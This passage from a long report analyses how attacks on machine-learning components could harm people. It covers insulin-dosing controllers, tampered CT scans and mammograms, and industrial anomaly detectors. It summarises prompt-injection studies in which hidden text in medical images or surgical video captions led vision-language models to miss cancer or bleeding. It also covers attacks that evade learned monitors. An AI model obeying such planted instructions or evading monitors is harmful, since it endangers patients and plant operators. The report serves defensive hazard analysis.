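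Glucose left the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL in 6,545 runs, or 37%. The rate was similar in both simulators, with 3,230 hazardous runs in Glucosym and 3,315 in UVA-Padova, out of 8,820 each. The paper reports 38.3% for Glucosym, but its counts give 36.6%. The lowest glucose in any run was about 20 mg/dL, far below the severe threshold. A wrong number inside the controller is therefore enough to take a simulated patient from a safe glucose level to a life-threatening one within a night. The forecasting study did not cover this part of the chain.

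The 37% figure includes high glucose as well as low, and only six of the 14 fault settings push directly towards too much insulin. It is also an average over a grid of faults that the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure the chance of a fault in real life or the success rate of an attacker, who would pick the worst setting and wait until the patient was asleep.

The KnowSafe faults also differ from the optimised attack on the forecast. Elnawawy and colleagues searched for readings that would fool a learned model, but they had no simulated patient. The KnowSafe runs had simulated patients, but the faults came from a fixed list and the two controllers used conventional formulas. Multiplying the first study's 67.4% by the second's 37% would be meaningless, since the second rate is not conditional on the first. An experiment that covered the chain would put the optimised readings through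 a learned model, a dosing rule and a simulated patient in a single run.

KnowSafe is a safety program that sits between the controller and the pump. It forecasts glucose up to two hours ahead and replaces a dangerous dose with a safer one. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the 6,545 hazardous runs with KnowSafe, it prevented the hazard in 92.8% of them. Glucose fell below 70 in 44 runs and never fell below 54. A simpler check that looked only one step ahead let glucose fall below 54 in 716 runs.

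A barrier in this position can also do harm. The team tested another design, a single neural network that took over whenever its dose differed too much from the controller's. This network intervened in 96.9% of the 11,095 runs in which nothing was wrong. It created a new hazard in 21.3% of them. KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% of these runs and created no new hazards.

The team also tested an attacker who knew how KnowSafe worked and paused the fault whenever KnowSafe would have raised an alarm. Glucose stayed in the safe range in every run. This attacker is more realistic than a random fault, but the test still relies on KnowSafe receiving correct sensor readings.

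### GlucOS and the three-hour bound

GlucOS, an iPhone app built by Venugopalan and colleagues, lets a patient use any predictive model, even a malicious one. It treats the model as untrusted and runs a simple controller alongside it that uses only the current glucose level and the insulin still active in the body. The researchers call this controller reactive because it doesn't try to predict meals. The GlucOS dosing function has 25 lines of code, compared with 1,192 in a popular open-source system, which makes it practical to check mathematically.

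Every five minutes, both controllers calculate a dose. GlucOS compares what the predictive model has caused the pump to deliver over the last three hours with what the safe controller would have delivered. If b is the patient's background insulin per hour, the rule is roughly

insulin delivered in 3 hours − safe controller's insulin in 3 hours ≤ 3b

When the predictive model has used up this allowance, GlucOS cuts the model's dose to stay within it. For a patient who needs 0.8 units an hour, the model can get at most 2.4 units ahead.

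The bound relies on the liver's constant release of glucose, which a person with type 1 diabetes needs background insulin to absorb. If the model wrongly predicts a meal and gives three hours' background insulin in advance, the liver's glucose should use it up over the next three hours. This works only if the pump holds back other insulin in the meantime, which the safe controller does because it counts the insulin that is still active. If it holds back all other insulin, the rule limits the predictive model to 3b in any three hours, which is the ordinary background rate. A malicious model can therefore deliver insulin early but can't keep adding more.

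The timing still poses some danger because, by the straight-line rule, 2.4 units would lower the 70 kg patient's glucose by about 106 mg/dL if they all acted before the liver caught up. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction could lead to low glucose in the worst case.

They tested the bound on 21 virtual patients with a model that ordered ten times the right dose.

| What set the dose | Average time between 70 and 180 mg/dL |
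|---|---|
| Safe controller alone | 82.48% |
| Good predictive model, no bound | 88.44% |
| Good predictive model, with the bound | 86.84% |
| Tenfold overdose, no bound | 0% |
| Tenfold overdose, with the bound | 78.22% |

Without the bound, the virtual patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL the entire time, which would probably have killed real people. With it, their average time in the target range stayed above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends. The bound lowered a good model's time in range by only 1.6 percentage points. Under attack, a patient's time in range was only about four points lower than with the safe controller alone, so the downside of trying an unknown model is fairly small.

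For the attacked patients, a hazard analyst would want the time spent below 70 rather than the time in range, which doesn't separate lows from highs. The 78.22% leaves nearly 22% of the time outside the range, while GlucOS's own security goal is less than 4% of the time below 70. The test also used a crude overdose. A subtler model could save its whole allowance for when the patient was already low, exercising or asleep.

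GlucOS has a different threat model from the Bluetooth attack. Venugopalan and colleagues assume that the sensor, the pump hardware and the phone's operating system are not compromised. An attacker can still manipulate the predictive model through food alone, without touching a device. For example, someone who prepares a restaurant meal could choose the amount of carbohydrate so that the patient's real glucose follows a pattern that causes the model to order too much insulin. The sensor would report this pattern correctly. The researchers did not test such a meal on anyone, but the tenfold overdose covers the most extreme output a fooled model could produce.

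The bound should help against such a meal because the safe controller receives the patient's true glucose level. It would help much less against a falsified reading. If the reading is 180 when the true level is 90, the safe controller also calculates a dose for 180, and the allowance for the predictive model is added to that dose. Both controllers therefore fail together, as the lane centring and lane departure warning did in the Camry.

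GlucOS has two other barriers, and both rely on the same sensor. One compares the measured change in glucose with the change expected from the patient's insulin. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, GlucOS stops the insulin, and after two hours it hands control to the patient. But if an attacker holds the readings high, glucose appears to be falling too slowly, so this check would not trigger. The other barrier is an alarm that uses the last 20 minutes of readings to project glucose 15 minutes ahead and warns if it will be low. False high readings would keep the alarm from sounding. A finger-prick test would be an independent check, since Elnawawy and colleagues assume that their attacker can't alter it, but patients have to think to do one.

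Of the seven people in the deployment, only one, whom the researchers call Bob, used GlucOS to control his insulin, starting in November 2023. In his first full week with the predictive model, his glucose was in range 97.2% of the time, up from 96.3% with the safe controller, and never fell below 70 mg/dL. GlucOS used the predictive model's dose 39.9% of the time and the safe controller's 27.1%, and the two agreed the rest of the time. The bound was therefore active quite often even though nobody had tampered with the model.

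Over 90 days, the check on Bob's glucose found a mismatch 9% of the time. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, so the system never reached the two-hour limit at which it would hand him control. The researchers reviewed one week with him and found that exercise explained all five of that week's longer episodes. This is useful for safety because a patient would switch off a check that fired constantly.

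The other six people were students who used only the alarms for two months. Their average time below 70 fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, although their sensors already had alarms. There was no control group, and the fall may partly reflect people paying more attention to their glucose during a study. Nobody attacked the seven people, so the deployment shows that people can live with these barriers, but the evidence that the barriers stop an attack comes from simulation. To test tampering with the software that operates the pump, the team attached a real pump to a stuffed animal. GlucOS detected every command that they added, dropped or changed.

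### From probability to exploitability

Manufacturers of medical devices usually analyse risk with the international standard ISO 14971. Each entry in the analysis links a hazard, a foreseeable sequence of events, a hazardous situation and a harm. ISO 14971 uses "hazard" for the potential source of harm, here the insulin, and "hazardous situation" for the state that STPA-Sec would call the hazard. The same format works with or without an attacker. An example without an attacker is a recall, collected by Zhou and colleagues, of a glucose sensor that may read falsely high because of the cancer drug hydroxyurea.

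| Part of the entry | Falsified reading | Interfering drug |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Insulin | Insulin |
| Sequence of events | Someone raises the readings on their way to the app, and the system gives extra insulin | The patient takes the drug, the sensor reads too high, and the system gives extra insulin |
| Hazardous situation | A patient with normal glucose has too much active insulin | A patient with normal glucose has too much active insulin |
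| Harm | Seizure, coma or death | Seizure, coma or death |

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. Analysts commonly split the likelihood in two:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. An analyst can estimate P₁ for the drug from the number of sensor users who take it, but has no comparable count for the attack. Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system, but the lack of known attacks is little help in estimating the risk from an attacker who has chosen a victim. They mention that Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, had the wireless function of his heart implant switched off because he feared an attack.

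AAMI TIR57, a US technical report on security risk for medical devices, follows the steps of ISO 14971 but starts from threats and weaknesses instead of failures. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance for manufacturers, finalised in 2023 and revised in 2025, says that past data can't give the probability of an attack. Manufacturers should instead assess exploitability, meaning how readily an attacker could use a weakness in the device or the system around it. The guidance treats security risk assessment as a separate process that has to exchange results with the safety analysis.

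Exploitability should replace only the attacker's step in P₁, which also includes the forecast, the dose and the time the insulin has to act. These later steps have ordinary probabilities that researchers can measure, as the simulators show. If the rating left these steps out, an insulin system with a three-hour bound and one without it would get the same rating for the same weak Bluetooth link. A better entry would add the probability of harm given the attack, as for the road patch.

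Rating each device separately can also hide a combined risk. In an example from Elnawawy and colleagues, one weakness lets an attacker change a glucose meter's readings, and another lets an attacker read data from the patient's phone. The phone's weakness looks minor on its own because reading meal times hurts nobody, but the meal times help the attacker choose false readings that the system will accept. Elnawawy and colleagues similarly criticize the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a widely used scale for software weaknesses, because it can give a loss of service the same rating in a shopping website as in an insulin system.

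Practice lags behind the guidance. Mitra and colleagues checked the public summaries of authorised machine-learning devices in April 2025. For more than 65% of the devices, the summary described either no security assessment or one they thought inadequate. No summary from before 2014 mentioned such an assessment, so reporting has at least increased since then. They also cite a study that traced over 80% of the adverse events reported for such devices to problems in acquiring data. A falsified reading enters at the same point, so better checks on incoming data would help with accidents as well as attacks.

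### Automating the search for attack scenarios

An app may work with dozens of sensors, phones and cloud services, each with its own weaknesses, and tracing them all by hand is slow. *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, May 2026) automates part of this work within STPA-Sec, which works from losses to unsafe commands to attack scenarios. The analyst still has to supply the control structure, a description of the device and the type of model. SAMD then works in three stages.

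1. It extracts the technologies that a device uses, such as Bluetooth or an operating system, from the manufacturer's documents.
2. It looks up the ten most recent entries for each technology in a public database of software weaknesses. A language model selects those that could let an attacker feed false data to the device's model.
3. For each remaining weakness, a language model writes a scenario in five steps, from the attacker's preparation to the effect on the patient.

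Hallajiyan and colleagues applied SAMD to five devices that the FDA had cleared.

| Device | What it does | Weaknesses SAMD selected | Confirmed by hand | Scenarios that both judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density in CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
| IDx-DR | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Analyses embryos for fertility treatment | 1 | 1 | 100% |
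| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

In the first stage, SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents and added no others. The documents were incomplete, however, because manufacturers keep many details confidential. In the second stage, SAMD retrieved 165 weaknesses and selected 57, of which the researchers confirmed 36 by hand. At that precision of 63.2%, an analyst would have to discard more than a third of the selected weaknesses. For d-Nav, the only one of the five that recommends an insulin dose, the analyst would have to discard more than half.

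To see whether SAMD had missed anything, the researchers checked 22 of the 108 weaknesses it had rejected and found none that mattered. They describe this as 100% recall in the sample. But the sample is small enough that SAMD could still have missed about a dozen of the 108. The check also did not cover weaknesses older than the ten most recent entries for each technology.

The third stage has the highest score but the weakest check. The researchers had GPT-4o write a scenario for each of the 36 confirmed weaknesses. A scenario passed only if two other language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both judged every step consistent with the device and the weakness. The reported accuracy of 95.3% is the average of the five percentages in the table, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17. Counted by scenario, about 32 of the 36 passed, or 89%. People evaluated only five scenarios,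 to choose between GPT-4o and two other models.

SAMD took just over three minutes for IDx-DR, its slowest case. The researchers estimate that the same work would take a person 5.5 hours, but they still recommend that a person review the results.

SAMD does not run a simulation, so the "impact" step in each scenario is a language model's description of what might happen to the patient. For d-Nav, that step depends on the patient or a caregiver, who sets the pump to the recommended dose and may notice that it is unusually high. d-Nav has only four confirmed weaknesses, so an analyst could follow up each one. The analyst could run the false readings it allows through a glucose simulator, with a stand-in for d-Nav's model, and record how low the glucose goes and how many hours the patient has to notice.

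## Altered medical scans and the clinician who reads them

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, can check a model's output against the scan, whereas a patient who doubts an unusually high insulin dose has little to check it against. Many diagnostic models only mark a suspicious spot or suggest a rating, and the radiologist decides what to report. The radiologist can therefore act as a barrier between a misled model and harm to the patient, but only by looking at something the attacker hasn't changed.

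### Missed disease and needless surgery

An attacker can remove signs of disease from a scan or add them.

| Link | Signs of cancer removed | Signs of cancer added |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's action | Someone alters the scan on its way to the reader | Someone alters the scan on its way to the reader |
| Model output | No cancer | Cancer |
| Clinician's decision | Sends the patient home | Orders a biopsy, surgery or repeat scans |
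| Physical state | A tumour grows untreated | A needle or scalpel enters healthy tissue |
| Time to harm | Months or years | Days or weeks |
| What could break the chain | Symptoms, or the next scan | A repeat scan, or a biopsy result before surgery |

When an attacker adds signs of disease to a scan, the hospital soon finds evidence against the diagnosis. A biopsy that finds no cancer will usually prevent surgery, although the needle may already have injured the patient, for instance by collapsing a lung. When the attacker removes signs of disease, there is far more time to correct the mistake than in an insulin overdose, but nothing prompts anyone to look again.

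Suppose one screening misses a tumour. If screenings come every T years and each later one finds the tumour with probability p, then on average

delay = T / p

With screening every two years and p = 0.9, the delay averages 2.2 years. If the attacker's software stays on the hospital network and hides the tumour each time, so that p falls to 0.1, the formula gives 20 years, though in practice the delay lasts until the patient has symptoms. An analyst working with ISO 14971 should therefore record whether the attack affects one scan or all of a patient's scans, since that changes both the severity and the probability of the harm.

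### Tampered CT scans in 2019

In *CT-GAN*, the best-known test of this attack, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained an image generator to add lung tumours to three-dimensional CT scans or remove them. With a hospital's permission, they also intercepted scans on its internal network, which carried the files unencrypted.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with tumours added, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumours removed. They missed cancer in only one of 30 readings of unaltered scans that showed it. A lung cancer model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 found cancer in all 30 scans with tumours added and missed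 it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed.

The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Added tumours still misled them in 60% of cases according to the study's introduction, and 70% according to its results section. The figures for removed tumours are 87% and 90%. The warned radiologists wrongly suspected a removal more often (in five of 23 judgements of untouched places) than they correctly identified one (in two of 30 judgements). These figures are rough because there were so few scans.

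The study also has some evidence about the treatment that might follow a misread scan. The radiologists agreed that all the patients with added tumours needed follow-up, and that about a third needed an immediate biopsy or operation. These were opinions about what should happen, and nobody measured how often a hospital would have operated before another test exposed the mistake.

Mirsky and colleagues argue that three radiologists were enough because their diagnoses agreed closely, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is a concern for a hazard analyst because a second reader adds little protection if both make the same mistake on an altered scan, and many breast screening programmes have two people read each image.

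### Altered mammograms in 2021

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) did a similar experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays) in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They trained one model to detect cancer and two image generators to add or remove signs of it, then altered the test images that the model had classified correctly.

Removing signs of cancer misled the model on 42 of 44 images (95.5%), and adding them misled it on 209 of 319 (65.5%). The combined rate, 69.1%, mostly reflects the images without cancer because there were many more of them. The 95.5% rate is the relevant one for an analyst tracing missed disease. Even without an attack, the model was a weak barrier because it missed 30 of the 74 unaltered images that showed cancer.

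Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. Next, they spent 19 to 32 minutes studying without a teacher, using 100 examples, each showing the original, the altered version and the difference between them. They then judged 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before → after training | Real images accepted as real, before → after training |
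|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

After training, the average share of altered images that the five readers spotted rose only from 46% to 49%, while the share of real images they accepted fell from 83% to 78%. The researchers still thought the training showed promise, particularly for more experienced readers. If one image in 1,000 had been altered, a reader performing at the post-training average would question more than 200 real images and still miss the altered one about half the time. Zhou and colleagues consider some false alarms tolerable, but a screening clinic couldn't work with that many.

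The specialists judged only whether the images were real and made no diagnoses. The study therefore measures how well readers detect tampering when asked to look for it, which is not part of routine reading.

### Fakes from general-purpose generators

The generators in both studies needed specialist training on medical images, but anyone can now use a general-purpose program. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of 17 radiologists in six countries. Half of the 264 X-rays were real, and the rest came from ChatGPT or a specialised generator. Only 41% of the radiologists noticed the ChatGPT images before they knew that the set contained fakes. Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Four AI models that can read images scored between 57%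 and 85% on the same task.

According to the urgent-care journal JUCM, the radiologists diagnosed the invented findings in fake images about as accurately as the findings in real ones, at about 92%.

Those X-rays were entirely artificial, but an attacker who wants to harm a patient would need an image that looks like that patient's own. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this case in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They used two general-purpose generators to produce diseased chest X-rays, either from a written description alone or from a description and a normal X-ray of a real person. Four radiologists spotted 56.1% of the fakes made from a description alone and 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, and wrongly called 7.6% of real X-rays fake. The generators redrew the whole image, so these results may not hold for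 a small change to an existing scan.

### Attacks on the model's output alone

In all of these studies, the radiologist and the model would receive the same false image. Other attacks mislead the model but leave the disease visible. Most recent work on these attacks concerns vision-language models, which take both images and text and answer in words.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, gave four vision language models images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. They added instructions to report the organ as healthy, either in the accompanying text or in the image itself. Some of the instructions in the images were too faint or small for a person to notice easily. GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without the attack and 89% with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the fewest in both conditions, at 17% and 57%. Newer models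 have replaced both, so these rates are out of date. A radiologist who looked at the image would still see the tumour, but the researchers did not test any human readers.

False text may be enough to mislead a model even if it contains no instruction. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) found in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* that the models relied mainly on text even when the image contained the evidence, and that irrelevant medical history influenced their output. An attacker adding a line to a patient's record or a clerk opening the wrong record could therefore cause the same error.

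During an operation, a wrong output could cause harm within minutes. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested four models on surgical video. With no attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5-VL detected bleeding in all ten clips that showed it. A caption on the video falsely stating that there was no bleeding reduced Gemini's accuracy to 77% and Qwen's to 42%. A caption falsely reporting bleeding reduced Qwen's accuracy on ten clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%. The study did not include surgeons. A surgeon who can see the bleeding directly has an independent view, but in keyhole surgery the surgeon and the model usually depend on the same camera.

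### Readers who follow a wrong model

Even a radiologist who has the unaltered scan may accept a model's wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

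| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The "AI" was simulated, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust. Other studies found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, and the AI sometimes marked healthy vessels. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of scans as unremarkable without these false marks and 23.3% with them. The share for very experienced readers did not change, but each figure is based on only 30 readings.

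*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) compared people's answers on X-rays before and after they saw the AI's. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 overall. The loss may be smaller than in the mammogram experiment because people had already given their own answer. Based on the overall figures, the AI would help on average unless it was wrong in more than about 74% of cases. But that average benefit wouldn't protect a chosen patient if an attacker made the AI wrong in that patient's case.

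A clinician can also read a scan correctly and then make the wrong decision. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), doctors training in breast imaging received wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. An analyst should therefore look at an attack's effect on biopsies and discharges as well as on the reading.

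Readers do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if it came from an AI rather than a person. They may have been more sceptical of the AI, or its mistakes may have been easier to see. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

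### When the clinician is an independent barrier

Whether the clinician can catch an attack depends first on where the attacker interferes.

| What the attacker changes | What the model receives | What the clinician sees | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stored scan, before anyone reads it | False scan | False scan | Someone with earlier scans or other tests |
| The model's copy of the scan, or the text sent with it | False input | True scan | The clinician |
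| The clinician's display | True scan | False scan | The model, if a disagreement prompts a check |

Even with the true scan, the clinician is independent only when forming a judgement without relying on the model. Suppose a patient has cancer and the hospital calls the patient back if either the model or the radiologist finds it. The model misses it with probability m, and a radiologist reading alone misses it with probability r. In a share f of cases, the radiologist simply adopts the model's answer. If their errors are otherwise independent, then

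P(cancer missed) = m × [f + (1 − f) × r]

When f is zero, this is m × r.

The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives a rough value for f, the fraction of cases in which the radiologist adopts the AI's suggestion regardless of their own reading. If a radiologist's own accuracy is a, the radiologist is right in f + (1 − f)a of cases when the suggestion is right, and in (1 − f)a when it is wrong. The difference between these two accuracies is f. It was 60% for the inexperienced radiologists and 37% for the very experienced ones, assuming that the mammograms with right suggestions and those with wrong ones were equally difficult.

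The other probabilities below are illustrative, except r = 0.9 for an altered scan, which matches the CT study's 81 missed cancers out of 90.

| Situation | m | r | Never follows the model | Follows it in 37% of cases | Follows it in 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% | 9% | 13% |
| Attack on the model's output | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 39% | 58% |
| Attack on the scan itself | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% | 84% | 86% |

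In the second situation, the radiologist's habits matter most. Having radiologists record their own reading before they see the model's would bring the result closer to 9%. In the third, doing this would make almost no difference, and even 81% is probably too low because the radiologist and the model miss the tumour for the same reason.

Hospitals need a way to detect altered scans that doesn't rely on radiologists noticing them. The scanner can attach a digital signature to each scan so that the viewing software detects any later change. The standard file format for scans already allowed this in 2019, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital use it. RSNA recommends signatures among other safeguards. Signatures would not detect a false entry in the patient's record or stop a radiologist from accepting a wrong answer about an unaltered scan.

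The rule for combining the model's and the radiologist's opinions also matters. Calling patients back if either finds cancer reduces missed cancers but increases false alarms. If an attack makes the model report cancer in 90% of healthy patients, at least 90% of them are called back, whatever the radiologist concludes. Calling them back only if both find cancer would cut this to 9% if the radiologist wrongly reports cancer in 10% of healthy patients. But with no attack, this rule would raise the share of missed cancers in the table from 2% to 28%.

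Another option is to send disagreements to a further reader for arbitration. This would help against both kinds of attack on the model's output, but it takes more staff time. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, which the double-reading study cites, an AI replaced the second of two radiologists. The programme found about as many cancers with half the human readings, but 38% more cases went to arbitration. If an attacker altered the scan itself, the AI and the remaining radiologist would probably agree, so the case would not go to arbitration.

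## Attacks on learned monitoring in an industrial plant

Operators at a chemical plant or a waterworks can't look inside most of the tanks and pipes, so they depend on sensors that report levels, flows and pressures. Some plants add a machine-learning anomaly detector trained on records of normal operation. It checks whether the readings still relate to one another as they did in those records and alerts the operators if they don't.

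Ordinary controllers still run the valves and pumps, so misleading the detector usually changes nothing in the plant. A tank overflows only if something else also goes wrong, such as a valve sticking or someone tampering with a controller. The attack removes the warning that would have given the operators time to step in.

### How a tank overflows without a warning

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore, starts with a tank of raw water. A controller reads the level sensor on top of the tank and closes the inlet valve when the tank is full. *Attack Rules* (2021) describes how an attacker could overflow the tank by holding the valve open while reporting a level between the low and high limits. An alarm based only on the level sensor would not go off.

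A learned detector has a better chance because it compares sensors with one another. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a design in which a model predicts each reading from the other sensors. The detector raises an alarm when

|predicted reading − reported reading| > τ

where τ is a threshold that the engineers choose. Suppose a tank with a base of 1 m² takes in 0.5 m³ an hour more than it lets out. Its level should rise by 500 mm an hour. If the sensor keeps reporting 700 mm and τ is 50 mm, the alarm sounds after six minutes. To prevent this, the attacker also has to falsify the flow readings until inflow and outflow seem to balance, and the false flows may then contradict other sensors.

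| Link | In the plant | What could break the chain here |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's action | Someone alters readings on their way to the detector | Sensor signals that the receiver can authenticate |
| Model output | The detector reports normal running | Related sensors that the attacker doesn't control |
| Second event | The inlet valve sticks open, or the attacker holds it open | Maintenance, or a valve that accepts only local commands |
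| Operator | Nobody notices the rising level | A separate gauge, or a walk past the tank |
| Safety system | The automatic shutdown doesn't close the inlet | A float switch with its own wiring |
| Physical state | The level passes the rim | An overflow pipe |
| Harm | Water floods a room, or a toxic liquid reaches people | A wall around the tank that holds spills |

Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, find the same structure in industrial attacks generally. To cause damage, attackers must both manipulate the process and keep defenders from responding in time. They add that an attacker could instead make a learned detector raise false alarms until operators ignore real ones.

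Virtual sensors need a different trace. These models estimate a quantity that is hard to measure directly, and a controller may act on the estimate. In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (2020), a neural network estimated how much fuel an engine was injecting. In one example, changing one sensor's readings by at most 1% and another's by at most 0.1%, which is within normal noise, raised the error from 4% to 15%. The example doesn't trace this error to any damage, but if a plant controller doses a chemical according to such an estimate, a wrong estimate can start an accident by itself.

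### Detection scores before and after an attack

Most published experiments measure how well an attacker can hide. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a detector on two water-distribution systems, BATADAL and WADI. BATADAL is a simulation with 43 sensors, and WADI is a physical testbed in Singapore, from which they used 82 sensors. They measured recall, here the share of time steps during an attack that the detector flagged. In the table, the attacker controls every reading.

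| System | Recall with nothing hidden | Attacker replays old normal readings | Attacker knows the detector fully | Attacker knows only normal readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Replaying old sensor readings was the simplest and most effective attack, but it required control of almost every sensor. On BATADAL, an attacker who replayed fewer than about 40 of the 43 sensors set off more alarms than one who hid nothing, because the old readings contradicted the true ones. Adjusting the false readings to fit the true ones worked with far less access. An attacker who knew the detector could cut its recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing four of the 82 sensors.

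Erba and colleagues also attacked the WADI testbed while it was running. They manipulated its equipment five times, for between one and 22 minutes. The detector caught four of the five manipulations when the readings were genuine and none when the researchers falsified them. It also raised two false alarms in seven hours of normal running. The researchers deliberately left physical effects out of the study, so it shows that the warnings disappeared but not whether any tank came close to overflowing.

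Recall also doesn't determine how likely operators are to miss an attack, because misses can cluster, as they do for a stop sign on a real road. With fifteen ten-minute attacks and a recall of 0.12, the detector might flag 72 seconds of every attack, warning the operators each time, or it might flag two attacks almost from start to finish and miss the other thirteen. A hazard analyst needs the share of attacks that raise no alarm early enough to act on. In this example, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 87%.

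Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, hid attacks on SWaT from a neural network that predicts readings over time. They had to falsify an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, or 3.74 of 26 when the data also included on/off signals.

*Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) reports a more reassuring result on SWaT data. In one attack, a falsely high level reading causes a tank to run too low. When the detector modelled only that sensor, an optimisation program found readings that evaded detection and would still have drained the tank. Once the detector also modelled a second signal, the readings that evaded it would no longer have drained the tank.

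The studies' results probably differ because of where the false readings go. In the tank example, the same reading has to get past the detector and push the controller into a mistake, and these aims conflict. Erba's and Zizzo's attackers altered only the data on its way to the detector and manipulated the process separately, so they faced no such conflict. An analyst should therefore check whether the detector and the controller receive their readings from the same point. The reassuring result also comes from recorded data, with a learned model standing in for the plant's response, and according to the study it still needs confirmation on a real testbed.

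*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on a liquid-mixing testbed with industrial Siemens controllers. The attacker was a learned program that timed small disturbances to wear out equipment and spoil the product without detection. Detection recall fell by 17% to 28% when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, by 29% to 69% with partial knowledge, and by up to 99.95% with full knowledge. Faster wear doesn't breach a limit at once, but it makes a second event, such as a stuck valve, more likely. The study did not cover other kinds of detection, such as checks against fixed physical rules.

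An attacker can also contaminate the records that engineers use to train the detector. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), most research has looked at evading a finished detector instead. Contaminated training data would matter to the trace mainly because the flaw that prevents a warning could be in place long before anything goes wrong.

### Attacks that reached a physical limit

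Ghafouri and colleagues reported physical effects as well as detection scores in a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant model that researchers often use as a test case. False sensor readings caused the controllers to let the reactor pressure pass 3,000 kPa within about two hours. The researchers describe this as beyond the safety limit and say that it could lead to an explosion. But Downs and Vogel, who published the process in 1993, set 3,000 kPa as the pressure at which the plant shuts down, so an explosion would also require the shutdown to fail.

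Ghafouri and colleagues do not state that a learned detector was in use during that run. In a separate experiment, they calculated how far an attacker with complete knowledge could shift each critical reading without triggering an alarm. Neural network detectors often allowed larger shifts than simple linear ones. They reduced the largest shifts by tightening the thresholds on the most exposed sensors and loosening them on the least exposed, which kept the number of false alarms about the same. Their target was one false alarm an hour, though, and operators who get 24 a day may well start to ignore alarms.

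An attack on a learned controller can cause harm without a second event, because the model's output is itself a command. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), a trained adversary attacked learned controllers of three simulated power grids. In most runs, a single attack caused a blackout. Adversaries trained against one controller also worked against others, so keeping a controller's code secret would not be enough to protect it. The adversary learned which power lines were critical, and some of the blackouts may be due more to the importance of those lines than to the controller's mistakes.

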